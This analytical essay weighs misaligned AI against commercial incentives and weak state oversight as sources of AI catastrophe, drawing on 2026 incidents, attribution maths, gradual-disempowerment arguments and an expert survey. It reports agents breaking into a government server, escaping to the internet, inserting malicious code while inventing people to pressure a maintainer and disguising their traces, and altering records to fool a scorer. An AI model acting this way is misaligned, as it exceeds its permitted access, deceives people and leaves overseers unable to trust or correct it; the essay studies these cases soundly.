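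OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models for misaligned activity. It waited another 30 days before telling Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, through a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia informed the country's signals intelligence agency five days later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public the following week. His government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law is adequate for AI.

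This is the clearest example of misaligned conduct among the four, since answering a question about health spending doesn't require breaking into a server. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the agent had "scaled the fence", but the technical details are not public, and it is hard to judge the agent's behaviour without knowing how well the server was protected.

OpenAI's slowness to report harm is the main evidence for blaming the firm. People who put commercial incentives first would expect a company to be slow to report harm that its victims have not noticed. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack. In Australia, where nobody outside the company knew, OpenAI took a month to report the harm. But Anthropic contacted its victims within three days, though they had not noticed the harm either. This difference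 suggests that a firm under competitive pressure still has some choice.

The Australian government had also failed to detect the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worry in Canberra. State capacity therefore matters in a second way, because a government also has to protect its own systems. A strict legal deadline for reporting breaches might have shortened the 30-day wait, but not the 54 days before it, when better monitoring of the portal could have helped.

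### The British institute's own tests

The incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in late July is the most useful case for separating the causes, because AISI has no products and no competitors. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within the limits.

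In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. It ended every run within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its account, the institute notified GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and contacted others affected. It plans to tighten limits on internet access, add live monitoring and check that each task can be solved as intended.

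AISI's mistakes were similar to those of the companies. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. It had judged this acceptable for weaker models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough. Nobody had built live monitoring for the tests, and faulty instructions led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

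Testing, then, can be careless even without a profit motive. Someone who considers commercial incentives the main risk could reply that companies decide how fast models improve, which forces public testers to keep catching up. That may be true, but competition would then affect testing indirectly, which is harder to demonstrate.

The incident also weakens the case for putting weak state capacity first. AISI had staff, expertise and the companies' cooperation, and it still failed to prevent the behaviour. It noticed sooner than the companies did. OpenAI took 11 days in July to discover that its agents were back on the internet and 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, while Anthropic took about three months. But AISI's tests began four days after OpenAI's disclosure, when everyone in the field had reason to be watching, so the comparison favours the institute.

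Observers disagree about what kind of misalignment the agents showed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* highlights the deception. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. AISI's view is closer to Schneier's, since AISI thinks the agent deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that the people were real.

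### What the three views predicted

The table compares each view's predictions with the four incidents. Anyone can produce such predictions after the event, so the predictions that fail are more informative than those that succeed.

| Threat model | Prediction | Did it occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Models overstep their limits whoever is testing them | Yes, at two companies and a public institute |
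| Misaligned AI | Agents seek extra access because it helps with their task | Yes, in all four incidents |
| Misaligned AI | More capable models behave worse | Unclear. OpenAI's persistent research model led the July attack, but Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped |
| Misaligned AI | Agents resist correction | No clear case. OpenAI's agents altered records, apparently to fool an automated scorer. An agent in AISI's tests disguised its earlier activity after a public challenge, which hid it from outsiders but did not stop AISI from ending the run |
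| Commercial incentives | Firms omit precautions they could afford | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic, though the motive is uncertain |
| Commercial incentives | Firms are slow to report harm that nobody else has noticed | Mixed. OpenAI took 30 days in Australia, and Anthropic took three |
| Commercial incentives | A tester with nothing to sell avoids such mistakes | No. AISI made similar ones |
| Weak state capacity | No public body discovers the problem before the company does | Yes, in all three company incidents |
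| Weak state capacity | A well-staffed public tester prevents the behaviour | No, although AISI ended it within an hour of noticing |

Misaligned AI is the explanation best supported by the four incidents, but the choice of incidents favours it. All four attracted attention because a model had misbehaved, so misbehaviour was certain to be among the causes. A list of rogue agents would omit a case in which a company harmed people by rushing an obedient product to market. The incidents also give only weak support to the misalignment view's most important prediction, that capable systems will resist correction.

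### Why the reductions exceed the total

Either better-aligned AI or better control by companies and governments could get nearly all the credit for preventing an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents would not have attacked if they had respected their limits. The attack also probably would not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the tests in June, and an inspector with the power to order a stop might have had the same effect.

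Suppose, with invented figures, that the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 12%. Solving alignment alone would cut it to 3%, slowing the race alone to 6%, and introducing strong oversight alone to 4%. The counterfactual reduction, the measure Ord applied to war between great powers, is 9 percentage points for alignment, 6 for the race and 8 for oversight. These reductions add up to 23 points, which is more than the total risk of 12%.

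The figures make sense once we sort the possible catastrophes by the causes they need. This is one way of doing so:

| Causes that the catastrophe needs | Risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI, the race and weak oversight | 5 |
| Misaligned AI and weak oversight | 1 |
| Misaligned AI only | 3 |
| The race only | 1 |
| Weak oversight only | 2 |

Solving alignment prevents every catastrophe that needs misaligned AI, or 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 points. Slowing the race prevents 5 + 1 = 6, and strong oversight prevents 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. Adding these totals gives 11 extra points because it counts the first row three times and the second row twice. The substation fire belongs in the first row because it needed all three causes.

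Campaigners could truthfully claim that alignment research would remove 75% of the risk, that oversight would remove 67%, and that ending the race would remove 50%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the 75% for alignment research doesn't mean that the other two causes share the remaining 25%.

Reductions can also add up to less than the total when one cause can replace another. After OpenAI closed its agents' first route to the internet in early July, the agents found a second within days. If either route is enough for an attack, closing only one prevents nothing, so each has a counterfactual reduction of zero, even though closing both would prevent the attack. A small reduction therefore does not prove that a cause is harmless.

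Assuming that everything else stays the same is also a problem, because the causes affect one another. Slowing the race would give researchers more time to work on alignment, and strong oversight would probably slow the race. Someone who includes these indirect effects will estimate a larger reduction in risk from addressing one cause than someone who leaves them out, even if they agree about all the facts.

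### Dividing the credit equally

The Shapley value divides a risk among its causes so that the shares add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among people who cooperate. To apply it to risk, analysts imagine removing the causes one after another, in every possible order, and record how far the risk falls at each step. Each cause's share is the average fall in risk from removing it, across all the orders.

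There are six ways to order three causes. Solving alignment removes 9 points in the two orders where it comes first and 3 points in the two where it comes last. When it comes second, it removes 4 points if we have already slowed the race and 3 if we have already introduced strong oversight. Its share is the average, (9 + 9 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 6, or about 5.2 points. The same calculation gives about 2.7 points for the race and 4.2 for weak oversight. Before rounding, the three shares add up to exactly 12. In this example, dividing each row of the table equally among the causes it needs gives the same answer.

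Shapley shares avoid the double counting, and they don't depend on the order in which the causes are listed, but the three reductions aren't enough to calculate them. Suppose that 5 points of risk needed both misaligned AI and weak oversight, 4 needed misaligned AI and the race, 2 needed the race and weak oversight, and 1 needed only weak oversight. Removing one cause at a time would still reduce the risk by 9 points for misaligned AI, 6 for the race and 8 for weak oversight. But the Shapley shares would be 4.5 for misaligned AI, 4.5 for weak oversight and 3 for the race, so misaligned AI would tie with weak oversight instead of coming first. To choose between the two versions, we would have to know the effect of removing two causes together, and from the incidents of 2026 we can only guess the effect of removing one.

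The shares also depend on how we divide the causes. Suppose we split the race into rivalry between firms and pressure from investors, giving four causes instead of three, and every catastrophe that required the race requires both. The commercial share then rises from 2.7 to 3.5 points and the share of misaligned AI falls from 5.2 to about 4.8, although the danger is the same.

Even with perfect information, a Shapley share would not show how much a government could achieve. Solving alignment first would remove 9 points rather than its share of 5.2, and slowing the race after that would remove only 1 more. Equal shares also do not imply equal guilt. Either removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym or stopping the run in June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but giving an agent an impossible task by accident is a different kind of mistake from letting it continue after an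 alarm.

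## Whether slow harm can become permanent

Neither a counterfactual reduction nor a Shapley share measures whether people could recover from the harm. This matters for the ranking because misaligned AI usually comes first on the grounds that people might never regain control from a capable system, whereas they can fine a reckless firm and vote out a negligent government. In the story of the repair agent, the power came back after several days. People had died, but the region could still hold an inquiry, change the law and rebuild the substation.

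Misaligned AI deserves extra weight, even if it is less likely to cause a disaster, as long as people can always undo the harm from bad markets and weak governments. If that slow harm can also become permanent, much of the extra weight disappears.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case for expecting people to stay in control. They call AI a normal technology, meaning that it will change society as electricity and other powerful technologies have, through people and institutions that decide how to use it.

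Narayanan and Kapoor start from the long delay between a new capability and its effect on people's lives. Researchers invent a method, companies build it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades even if the models improve quickly. One of their examples is a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly, and regulators add their own checks.

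In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. An AI that rewrites its own code still has no factory, bank account or legal authority unless somebody provides one. They also think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

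If they are right, a sudden takeover is very unlikely, because people could stop the system at any of several slow stages. This mainly undermines Carlsmith's fifth premise, that a failure would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.

The incidents of 2026 have since cast some doubt on two of these claims. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so some of the risk arose during development. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI also had difficulty controlling agents, although all three employ experts. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the three organisations had left out ordinary precautions and that the damage was small. But if experts keep forgetting such precautions, taking them is not easy in practice. Kapoor has also complained since the incidents that nobody has a standard safety test for agents,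 and without one it is harder to know whether a method of control works.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view does much less to rule out harm from a badly governed industry. Such harm spreads through the same products and organisations as the benefits, so slow adoption only delays it. Cigarettes, for example, spread gradually and did harm without anyone losing control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend work they admire, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

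The main defence Narayanan and Kapoor propose is resilience, the ability of institutions to adapt to harm that nobody foresaw. They first recommended it for possible catastrophes and have since said it also matters for more diffuse harm. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, is an encouraging example because it led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. But resilience requires institutions that can change, and air traffic control, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite to explain why AI will spread slowly, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. Institutions this slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to correct its harms.

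### Many disruptions and one trigger

AI might also damage society's resilience. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does little damage but the combined damage can be irreversible.

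She illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they expect to be watched. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust what they hear resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

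A simple model with invented figures shows how one event can overwhelm a society that has been coping. Suppose public bodies can solve ten serious AI problems a year and eight new ones arise, so there is no backlog. Suppose also that every ten unsolved problems tie up enough staff to reduce annual capacity by one problem. At a backlog of 20, capacity falls to eight a year, so any larger backlog keeps growing. A shock that adds 15 problems at once reduces capacity to 8.5, which is still more than eight, and the public bodies clear the backlog in about 15 years. A shock that adds 25 reduces capacity to 7.5. The backlog then grows every year, slowly at first, and after about 30 years the public bodies can solve nothing.

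The model explains how a collapse could happen but not why it would be permanent, since outsiders could still help and survivors could set up new institutions. To show that the catastrophe would be existential, Kasirzadeh has to show that the collapse would be unrecoverable. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19 as a crisis that began in one region and quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

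When regions are closely connected, a ruined one may have no intact neighbour to help it recover. But connection mainly explains why a collapse would spread, and survivors might still rebuild over the following centuries. The world's economies and supply chains also largely recovered from COVID-19. Her argument gives good reason to fear that accumulated harm could cause a global catastrophe, but weaker reason to think the catastrophe would be permanent.

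Critics might also say that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor how harms combine, although she accepts that identifying early warning signs is still an open problem.

### Harms that weaken the response

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) describes in more detail how one harm makes another worse. A polycrisis is a set of crises that aggravate one another. Bales starts from assumptions that Narayanan and Kapoor could mostly accept. He assumes that power is shared among many people and institutions, so nobody can ignore united opposition from the rest of the world. Change is fast, but people can keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools. He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and central to the economy, and that AI agents are common but none will try to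 conquer the world in pursuit of a harmless-looking goal. If catastrophe can still happen under these assumptions, ruling out a sudden takeover would not make people safe.

The model makes three claims. HARMS is the claim that AI will do several kinds of damage that we can usefully consider separately, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. INTERACTION is the claim that their combined harm would be much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. CATASTROPHE is the claim that this combined harm would be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

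Bales supports INTERACTION mainly by describing harms that weaken society's ability to deal with other harms. Unemployment and inequality can produce people who see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it, and the unrest weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power to act may have little reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what has gone wrong. Harms like these make the backlog grow in the invented model. So a firm's externality can do extra damage by weakening the government that would have regulated the firm.

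Bales describes three ways the combined harm could become existential. A few dictators, companies or countries could come to control almost everything. People could hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow interests or poor measures of success, such as economic output instead of well-being. Or a power-seeking AI system could take over more easily, because it would already hold a lot of power and a divided society would be slow to notice the danger. These outcomes can depart from Bales's starting assumptions, which describe only how the process begins.

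Slow harm becomes permanent only if something keeps its effects in place. Bales suggests that if power becomes concentrated, elites could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to stay in control, perhaps for a long time. But many long-lived dictatorships have eventually fallen, so the argument needs a reason to think these would not. In a takeover, the AI system itself would make the loss permanent. Slow harm then matters because it raises the risk from misaligned AI, which gives people who fear misalignment a reason to care about inequality and disinformation too.

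The best objection is that harms can also interact in helpful ways. Bales concedes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, that AI might make governments more capable, and that a series of crises might make people warier of a takeover. He doubts that wariness would help much in a society that was already losing its ability to handle problems. He sets the other examples aside because he wants to study the worst scenarios, in which he expects the harmful interactions to dominate. NASA engineers similarly study how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will. His model is therefore useful for finding dangers, but not for estimating how likely they are.

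This point makes a large difference in the invented model. If every ten unsolved problems alarmed voters enough to add one to the number of problems public bodies could solve each year, those bodies would clear even the backlog of 25 within eight years.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest reason why people might permanently lose the ability to respond. It uses the word "alignment" for societies as well as AI systems, meaning how far a system satisfies what people want. It describes today's economies, cultures and states as fairly well aligned, though far from perfectly. People can steer these institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also serve people because they need people, which is harder to notice because it has always been true.

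Workers receive about 60% of economic output in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. This dependence is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, because they rely less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the military.

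AI could make firms, governments and culture everywhere depend less on people. A firm that replaces its workers with cheaper AI puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, and wages make up a shrinking share of income. Governments then get more of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. If they also automate the police and the army, protest becomes much less effective. Culture may change too, as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch and become their advisers and companions.

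Suppose, with invented figures, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing workers and their spending. A general strike that stopped this income for a month would cost it nearly 7% of its annual revenue. If taxes on AI profits later reduced the workers' share to 10%, the same strike would cost less than 1%, and the government could probably wait for it to end.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable and may even grow richer but lose influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws on a similar scenario, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford to survive. It places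 most of the protection late in this process, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Welfare payments could help meet those needs, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the payments would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

In this account, the process could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted, because competition between firms and between countries drives it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems would not be enough to stop it. Alignment might even contribute to it, since a government is unlikely to replace its soldiers with machines that disobey.

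Slow harm becomes irreversible only if people lose their leverage before they use it. This loss of leverage explains permanence better than a general collapse does, because the usual ways of correcting a bad government all rely on the government needing people. But rulers will still need people who can refuse to cooperate until AI and robots can do almost all useful work, including policing and war.

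### Whether people would notice in time

Kulveit and colleagues argue that whatever people used to defend their jobs and influence would come under pressure too. People would presumably notice what they were losing, and many of them can still vote. They might ask the state to protect jobs, for example, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens might also fall behind countries that did not, so the most powerful economies could be those where people had the least power.

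Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this too passive. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the resistance that new technologies have repeatedly provoked. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations.

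He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because countries differ. The European Union's traditions of workers' rights and social security may help it cope with job losses, while China's government can control how companies use AI. Fear of advanced AI might also change the course of its development before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

The criticism is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries as society grows more fragile, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution. But the critic is right that neither account examines how resistance might succeed, and it is more realistic to expect a society to resist than to decline towards disaster without a fight.

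Jedlička's examples don't settle whether resistance would succeed. The Luddites noticed the threat immediately and organised against it, but the machines stayed. The writers had more success because the studios still needed scripts. Both cases fit the view that resistance works while employers and governments depend on the people resisting. Jedlička warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they have done so before, since those that failed to did not survive to be counted. He also accepts that a government might crush an uprising and fix a society's path permanently.

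Timing therefore matters more than whether people eventually notice. Relative disempowerment would be especially easy to miss because the economy would be growing and many people would be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of income that goes to workers and the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes. If these measures moved sharply, citizens could act while they still had leverage, though they might not.

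The belief that markets and governments can be corrected is reasonable today but may not stay so. It depends on firms and states needing people, and sufficiently capable AI could remove that need without being misaligned. People who rank misaligned AI as the greatest risk can still argue that a hostile system would act faster and resist correction more effectively than firms or states, but they can't take for granted that harm from the other two sources is reversible.

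### How long leaded petrol lasted

Leaded petrol shows how slow correction can be even when people keep all their leverage. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In 1924, five workers died after making the additive at a New Jersey refinery. In 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government realised what was happening.

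Henderson was largely right. In 1926, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and for decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first rules to reduce lead in petrol in 1973, 48 years after Henderson's warning. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after the warning.

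Leaded petrol was phased out partly for a reason unrelated to lead poisoning. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters widely in 1975 to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins the converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol anyway. Without the converters, the phase-out might have taken even longer.

Someone who trusts societies to correct slow harms can point out that every country did eventually phase out leaded petrol. The damage to children's brains was permanent for those children, but it did not destroy humanity's prospects, and no government lost the power to ban the fuel. Someone who doubts correction can answer that 96 years is far too long if a harm keeps growing, or if it weakens the people who would have to stop it. Leaded petrol did not become harder to ban each year. The companies that sold it had lobbyists and scientists, but they still needed customers and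 obeyed the bans.

One product isn't enough to estimate how quickly governments act on average, and leaded petrol is a well-known example partly because they took so long to ban it. They banned some other chemicals much faster.

### Sixty-four months of the AI Act

AI regulation in Europe has moved much faster than the regulation of leaded petrol did. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began 64 months later, in August 2026.

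AI was also improving quickly. METR measures progress by the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would double about nine times, a 512-fold increase, in the 64 months between the Commission's proposal and the date it could enforce the rules. Systems that could manage a one-minute task at the start would manage one of eight and a half hours by the end. METR estimates faster growth in recent years, so nine doublings may be too few.

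The comparison doesn't show that AI became 512 times more dangerous. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related technical work, and a model that finishes longer tasks may never be used to cause harm. The tasks also don't measure adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be the slowest stage. If hospitals and banks take ten years to trust a new model, lawmakers have more time than the nine doublings suggest.

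Counting from April 2021 also makes the law look slower than it was. That month's proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when these models became a prominent political issue, the wait was 45 months, or between six and seven doublings. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and developers' duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Legislators chose these intervals to give companies and officials time to prepare, so not all of the delay came from an inability to act faster.

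The legal power to demand documents or order changes still applies when models become much more capable than the ones legislators had in mind. The inspectors' methods are more likely to become outdated, because a test that finds dangerous behaviour in one model may miss it in the next. The AI Office could therefore get its legal powers on time and still fall behind in using them.

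## What experts say when they rate the dangers on one scale

Carlsmith estimated only the danger from misaligned AI, so his 5% can't be used to compare that danger with those from hasty firms or understaffed governments. Saeri and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in their Delphi study. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI on one scale, including misalignment, competition between developers and failures of governance.

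### How the panel worked

Panel members came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Universities employed 102 of them, governments 12, and frontier AI companies 9. The panel held governments and frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, most responsible for preventing harm, but few of its members worked for either.

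The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each was to result from a risk between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, with no new measures against AI risk, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

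Each level covers ten kinds of harm. The table shows two of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
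| 5. Catastrophic | More than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The other eight include damage to infrastructure, the environment, privacy and democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached.

### The chance of a catastrophe by 2030

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table lists the two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe, followed by those closest to the dangers compared here. "Power centralization" means AI concentrating wealth and power in a few hands.

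| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation | Experts who claimed the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | Shown only on a chart | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 68 |
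| Governance failure | 14–17% | Shown only on a chart | 5–10% | 155 |

Two rows contain inferred figures. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigation would lower the figure for misalignment by 8 points to 9%, so it must be about 17% without mitigation. They give a single range of 14 to 17% that covers both competitive dynamics and governance failure. Since competitive dynamics is at the top of that range, governance failure is probably close to 14%. With mitigation, governance failure must be between 5% and 10%, because it is not among the five risks that stay above 10%.

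These differences are too small to rank the causes. Power centralization is 1.4 points above competitive dynamics, but the margin of error on that gap is about 8 points either way, calculated from the published intervals and assuming the two groups of raters are independent. To detect a real difference of 1.4 points, the study would have needed more than 2,000 experts rating each risk. Dangerous capabilities is almost 5 points above competitive dynamics, and even that gap could be due to chance.

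The intervals also account only for chance variation in which experts took part. An interval can be narrow even if the panel as a whole is too worried or not worried enough.

An average can also hide disagreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of the raters put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at 65% and the rest put it at 5%. The average would be 17%, a figure that no rater gave. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks without a historical record, such as misalignment.

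The experts' comments on misalignment differ widely. One expected models to complete 40 to 80 hours of engineering work on their own by 2030, and thought it quite likely that hidden misalignment would then lead to catastrophe. Another doubted that any AI tool could yet create its own goals, and thought a laboratory with such a tool in private testing would probably not release it. Since the attack on Hugging Face, keeping a model unreleased looks less reassuring than that expert assumed.

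### Ranking by average severity

The study's headline list of the five most severe risks uses a different measure. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the severity levels from 1 to 5 and averages them, weighting each by its probability. Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tie for first at 3.49, followed by power centralization at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Misalignment and governance failure are not in the top five.

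The step from severe to catastrophic counts for no more in the score than the step from negligible to minor, which limits how far this result supports putting commercial incentives first. A risk that was certain to kill a few dozen people would score 3, and so would a risk with an even chance of doing nothing and of killing several million. Competitive dynamics ties for first because the experts expected it to do a lot of harm below the catastrophic level. That is a good reason to worry about it, but most people have a different reason for comparing it with a loss of control.

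### What mitigation would change

The panel expected mitigation to cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, from misalignment by just under half, and from power centralization by about two fifths. If these judgements are right, the race between developers is one of the easier dangers to reduce.

Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with higher ratings have more room to fall. That cannot be the whole explanation, since competitive dynamics started slightly lower than power centralization and ended much lower. One panellist thought developers could ease competition between them by setting up a shared insurance company that policed its members, because none of them wants an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Another wrote of power centralization that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust law moves slowly.

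The scenario may explain more of the difference, because it assumes that organisations and governments make sensible efforts to reduce risk. A firm that does so has already resisted some of the pressure to hurry, and a government that does so has already corrected some of its failure to govern. The experts were therefore partly rating how bad these two problems would be if people had begun to solve them. The rating for misalignment includes no such assumption, since a careful firm may still not know how to align its system.

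The experts also had to imagine the mitigations for themselves. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, and they accept that the experts may have had different policies in mind. For example, one may have pictured a few voluntary tests and another a licensing law.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The top level of the scale has a threshold of a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Governments compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which they base on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million in 2023. At that value, a million deaths is a loss of $13.2 trillion, or 132 times the financial threshold.

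Substantial harm begins at one death or $1 million, and severe harm at about a hundred deaths or $100 million, so one death is equivalent to $1 million at both levels. The mismatch between deaths and dollars is largest at the top of the scale, the catastrophic level, where one death is equivalent to only $100,000.

Panellists were instructed to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a risk that could cost $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if it did not threaten a million lives. A loss of that size is a realistic possibility in a world economy of more than $100 trillion a year. One panellist spread the threshold over five years, arrived at $20 billion a year, and wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already do more damage than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would qualify, even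 if AI was making society better off overall.

Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks were already costing more than that each year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion is too large for level 4 but too small for level 5. They acknowledge that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally bad, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

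At the other extreme, level 5 is too broad. It includes both a million deaths, about one in 8,000 of the people alive, and human extinction. Two risks could therefore both have a 17% chance of catastrophe even if one threatens mainly expensive accidents and the other extinction. People who put misaligned AI first usually do so because it could cause extinction, so the study doesn't measure the main reason for their ranking. How much more extinction should count is partly an ethical question, so estimates of probability can't settle it.

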